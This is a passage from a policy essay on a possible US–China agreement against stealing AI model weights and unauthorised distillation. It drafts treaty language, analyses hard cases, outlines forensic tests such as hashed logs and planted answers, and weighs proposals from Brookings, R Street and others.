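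A worldwide norm would be weaker still, judging by the one against attacking civilian infrastructure in peacetime. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Redlines and China* reports that all UN members, including China, have repeatedly affirmed that norm, but it also warns that Chinese military units are preparing to sabotage American infrastructure. Because of the norm, the United States can still say that China broke a rule it had accepted. A similar norm against AI model theft would also have to overcome opposition from Washington, because Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposes global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

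In 2015 the G20 adopted its text seven weeks after the US–China pledge and followed the pledge's wording closely. Starting with a US–China agreement would make sense for model theft too, since few governments in the middle will sign a rule about a dispute those two countries haven't settled.

### A model text

The 2015 pledge banned commercial theft only when the thief intended to help companies compete. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusts the other to judge intent (Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*). A better text would define the banned act by what the thief takes and how. It might read:

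1. A state will not take the unpublished weights of a model that a company offers to customers, or the reasoning that the company deliberately hides, by breaking into a computer or through an insider. It will not help anyone else to do so. The purpose makes no difference.
2. When a state receives specific evidence that people in its territory are doing what part 1 forbids, it will take reasonable steps under its own law to stop them. It will do the same if they use false identities or stolen credentials to collect a model's answers in bulk for training another model.
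3. The complaining state will hand over the records it relies on. The other state will preserve related records, reply within 60 days and explain any refusal.
4. If a state doesn't reply, or leaves proven conduct alone, the others may publish the evidence and then restrict the people and companies involved. They will lift the restrictions when the conduct stops. They will not restrict a company merely for distilling a model or for breaking its terms of service.

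Part 1 does not cover armies' own models, so intelligence agencies could keep spying on each other's military systems. But they would have to give up the best commercial models as targets, which is a lot to ask because those models are useful to armed forces. The agencies of both countries would probably lobby to put the intent test back.

Part 2 avoids the argument over whether Beijing "likely" knew about the known campaigns, because a government's duty begins when it receives evidence, regardless of what it knew before. The drawback is that a copier can run one campaign before any government has to act.

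The last two parts would worry both governments. American companies would have to show a foreign government how they detect copying, which would help the next copier. Beijing would have to accept in advance that other countries may punish its companies. In return, it would get a promise that Chinese laboratories that follow the rules are safe from sanctions over distillation. Washington could still blacklist those laboratories for military ties or diverted chips, and Beijing would suspect it of using those grounds as a pretext.

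### Five hard cases

Suppose a spy service copies the weights of a closed commercial model and gives them only to its own army. The 2015 pledge allowed this. Part 1 forbids any country from doing it, and also covers a bribed employee who walks out with the weights on a drive. But the army has no reason to publish or sell the model, so the victim might never learn where the weights went.

A government doesn't breach part 1 if a private laboratory copies a model through false accounts and officials do nothing to stop it. But once Washington hands over specific evidence, Beijing has to act, and it could hardly claim that it has no means of doing so. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities had implicitly tolerated researchers reaching American models through overseas proxies, but recently instructed users to uninstall Anthropic's models because of alleged surveillance. If officials can discourage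 people from using Claude on security grounds, they can also tell six companies to close their reseller accounts.

Universities are a harder case. The text doesn't cover a researcher in Lyon who opens an account in her own name and trains a small model on the answers, against the provider's terms. EU copyright law takes a similar approach, letting research organisations mine any works they can lawfully access and voiding contract terms that forbid this. A student in Shanghai can't open such an account, so she may rent a foreign phone number registered to somebody else, which is a false identity. Beijing would then have to reply only if 10,000 answers counted as "in bulk", so the drafters would have to choose a number and apply it to a whole project, not to each account.

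A firm that trains on answers from a rival's open-weight model hasn't lied to anyone and can run the model on its own machines. Part 4 protects the firm even if the model's licence forbids the practice, as Meta's did for its Llama models until mid-2024. Both governments need this exclusion. Without it, Beijing could demand an investigation of an American start-up that broke a Chinese licence, and Nvidia, which has trained on DeepSeek R1's answers, would want to know how far such complaints could go. If an American company used false accounts to copy a closed Chinese model, part 2 would oblige Washington to stop it, which gives Beijing a reason to sign.

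The agreement would not cover the purchase of chat logs. The reseller opened accounts under false names, but it did so to serve paying users, and the laboratory that later buys the logs has deceived nobody. The drafters could add a ban on knowingly buying answers obtained by fraud, similar to laws against receiving stolen goods, but laboratories would then avoid finding out. Requiring buyers to ask where a dataset came from would work better. That rule would also apply to American companies that buy text scraped from websites against the owners' wishes, so Silicon Valley might well oppose it.

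### What the records can prove

A provider's logs can connect accounts to a company, as Anthropic says its own did, but they can't show what the company did with the model's answers or whether a government was secretly involved.

The logs also belong to the accuser, who could edit them or pick the worst examples. Hashing offers a simple partial solution. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. A provider could send the fingerprint of each day's logs to a neutral registry without revealing any customer's prompts. If it later disclosed the logs in a dispute, an investigator could recompute the fingerprints and check them against the registry to confirm that nobody had changed the logs since. The provider could still disclose only the days that suited it, unless the rules let the other side request more.

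To show that a laboratory trained on the answers, investigators can examine its model. Suppose a provider gives the suspect accounts harmless but arbitrary answers to 20 obscure questions, choosing each at random from ten equally good options, and deposits the list with the registry. A model that never saw these answers should match about two of them by luck. If a new model matches ten or more, the probability of that happening by chance is

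$$\sum_{k=10}^{20}\binom{20}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{20-k}\approx 0.000007,$$

or about one in 140,000. Tom Sander and colleagues at Meta demonstrated a related test in 2024 with watermarks, faint statistical patterns that a provider can put into its model's text. When only 5 percent of a student model's training text carried the watermark, they could still detect it with similar confidence.

A careful copier could remove much of this by having another model rephrase every answer or discarding odd ones. The test also assumes that an untrained model would pick each option equally often, which investigators would have to check on other models. A positive result shows only that the answers reached the laboratory. They could have come through false accounts, purchased logs, or a website where somebody had posted them.

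Open weights make such tests much easier to share. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper point out in The Wire China, in a discussion of safety checks, that anyone can inspect an open-weight model without trusting its developer or setting up arrangements between governments. A Chinese institute could likewise run the planted-answer test on Kimi K3 and compare its result with an American one. The accused Chinese companies mostly publish their weights, so their models would be easier to test than those of an American company accused of copying a Chinese model.

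Weight theft is easier to define than unauthorised distillation but harder to check. Investigators know how to read the traces of a break-in, but to prove that a thief's model is the stolen one they would have to compare its parameters with the original's, and a spy service won't hand over its copy.

### Who would judge?

Neither the United States nor China has an institution that both would accept as a judge, or even one with clear authority to speak for its own government. The Asia Society paper calls this an "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing advanced models but can't compel companies to act. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop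 publishing its evaluations. China divides the work among several ministries and a network of AI safety institutes, and hasn't clearly put anyone in charge of assessing advanced models.

CAISI would be an awkward judge in a case about Anthropic's losses because it depends on voluntary agreements with the company. An international network of AI safety institutes has existed since November 2024, but it excluded China from the start.

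A small joint panel might work if governments asked it only factual questions, such as whether the disclosed logs match the registered fingerprints and whether the model reproduces the planted answers more often than chance would explain. Engineers from both countries could answer these questions and sign the same findings, while each government decided for itself whether the facts amounted to a breach. Asking the panel what a minister knew or intended would bring back the problem that made the 2015 wording fail.

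The panel would also need engineers. When the two governments held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent mainly technical people, the Chinese sent diplomats, and the talk drifted into trade and politics, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). The Asia Society paper describes the American team as generalists too, which suggests that the participants' qualifications are open to dispute.

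### Should the two governments sign anything?

Paul Triolo, the consultant quoted earlier on Huawei, wants the dialogue to produce a crisis-management mechanism through which the two governments would define red lines on model theft, AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, military escalation and use by outside groups. Red lines help most when each side knows beforehand what the other will treat as serious. At present, Beijing can't easily tell whether Washington regards stealing model weights as ordinary espionage or as something closer to an attack, and it might find out only after its spies had stolen them.

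Triolo is less confident about the setting for talks. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes him criticising an Anthropic memo for not explaining why deeper safety talks would survive "sharper competitive denial" (tighter limits on what China can buy). The November summit went ahead three days after the new rule on renting chips came out, so talks can survive at least one such step. But they produced nothing on the subjects where the two countries are rivals.

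MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, think Triolo's plan is too ambitious. They want specialists to exchange test methods and safety techniques regularly, without bargaining or aiming for shared norms, and they would leave red lines until the two sides trust each other more. Their model is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each government already wanted to do that for its own reasons, so neither had to rely on the other.

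This account explains well why the nuclear statement was easy and why a promise about theft would be harder. No president would give a machine control of nuclear weapons because a rival had done so, but a state benefits from stealing a rival's weights whether or not the rival does the same. A joint statement of the Brookings kind would therefore change little unless someone penalized violations. The modest agenda would still help, because engineers who had spent two years comparing tests would run the panel described above better than strangers appointed during a dispute.

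*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, accepts talks and voluntary norms but warns against signing binding limits. It cites two earlier treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleship tonnage, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the countries that had complied were left with navies built to the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in history. In R Street's view, an AI treaty would fare worse because inspectors cannot count AI the way they count ships.

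Both treaties limited what a country could build. A ban on taking weights wouldn't stop American companies from training models, so the United States could leave it at any time without having fallen behind. The Soviet example is more troubling for part 1, because China might steal a model undetected while the NSA obeyed the rule. How much that matters depends on how much the United States now gains from stealing Chinese weights. The public can't know that, but the gain can't be very much while Chinese companies publish their best models. If they stop publishing them, the gain will grow, and so will China's interest in keeping the ban.

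Companies would be foolish to relax their security because of such a promise, and R Street's warning applies best here. A pledge would do more harm than good if it led a laboratory to drop even one safeguard.

Bessent's May remark about non-state actors suggests another basis for agreement. A terrorist group or criminal gang that got the weights of a leading model could remove its safeguards and run it where nobody could shut it off. The essays in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* describe biological weapons as an especially serious danger and mention cheap drones that find and strike targets on their own. The argument is that neither government wants such groups to have these capabilities, so a ban on weight theft should be the easiest first step.

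Kimmel's survey offers some support. He asked seven former US officials who had dealt with Beijing and six people active in unofficial AI talks to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value. The top four overall were risks from non-state actors, nuclear risk, biosecurity controls and AI's help in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The former officials were more pessimistic, giving only nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair open-source software a better than even chance of progress. The survey had only thirteen respondents, most of whom Kimmel found through his own contacts.

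However, fear of terrorists gives each government a reason to guard its own models and catch private thieves, but not to stop its own spies from stealing the other's models. A state that steals a model may even believe it will guard it better than the company did. The same fear applies more strongly to open weights, since a gang can download Kimi K3 without stealing anything. But MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure on its open models as a covert attempt to hold it back.

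For weights, shared fear therefore supports parts 2 and 3 of the model text better than it supports part 1. The two governments could agree that if anyone steals the weights of an advanced model, the victim's government will warn the other, and both will help to trace the file and arrest the thieves. They already have a channel for AI incidents, but neither is known to have said whether a stolen model counts as one. Saying that it does would take one sentence and would not commit either side to trusting the other's spies. Washington would also learn whether Beijing answers when both want to catch the thief.

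A promise by the two states not to steal from each other would be worth less than that at first. As with the 2015 pledge, Beijing would probably restrain its hackers for as long as it expected a breach to have consequences, then leave the theft to people it could disown. Under Part 2, Washington could at least ask what Beijing had done about those people.
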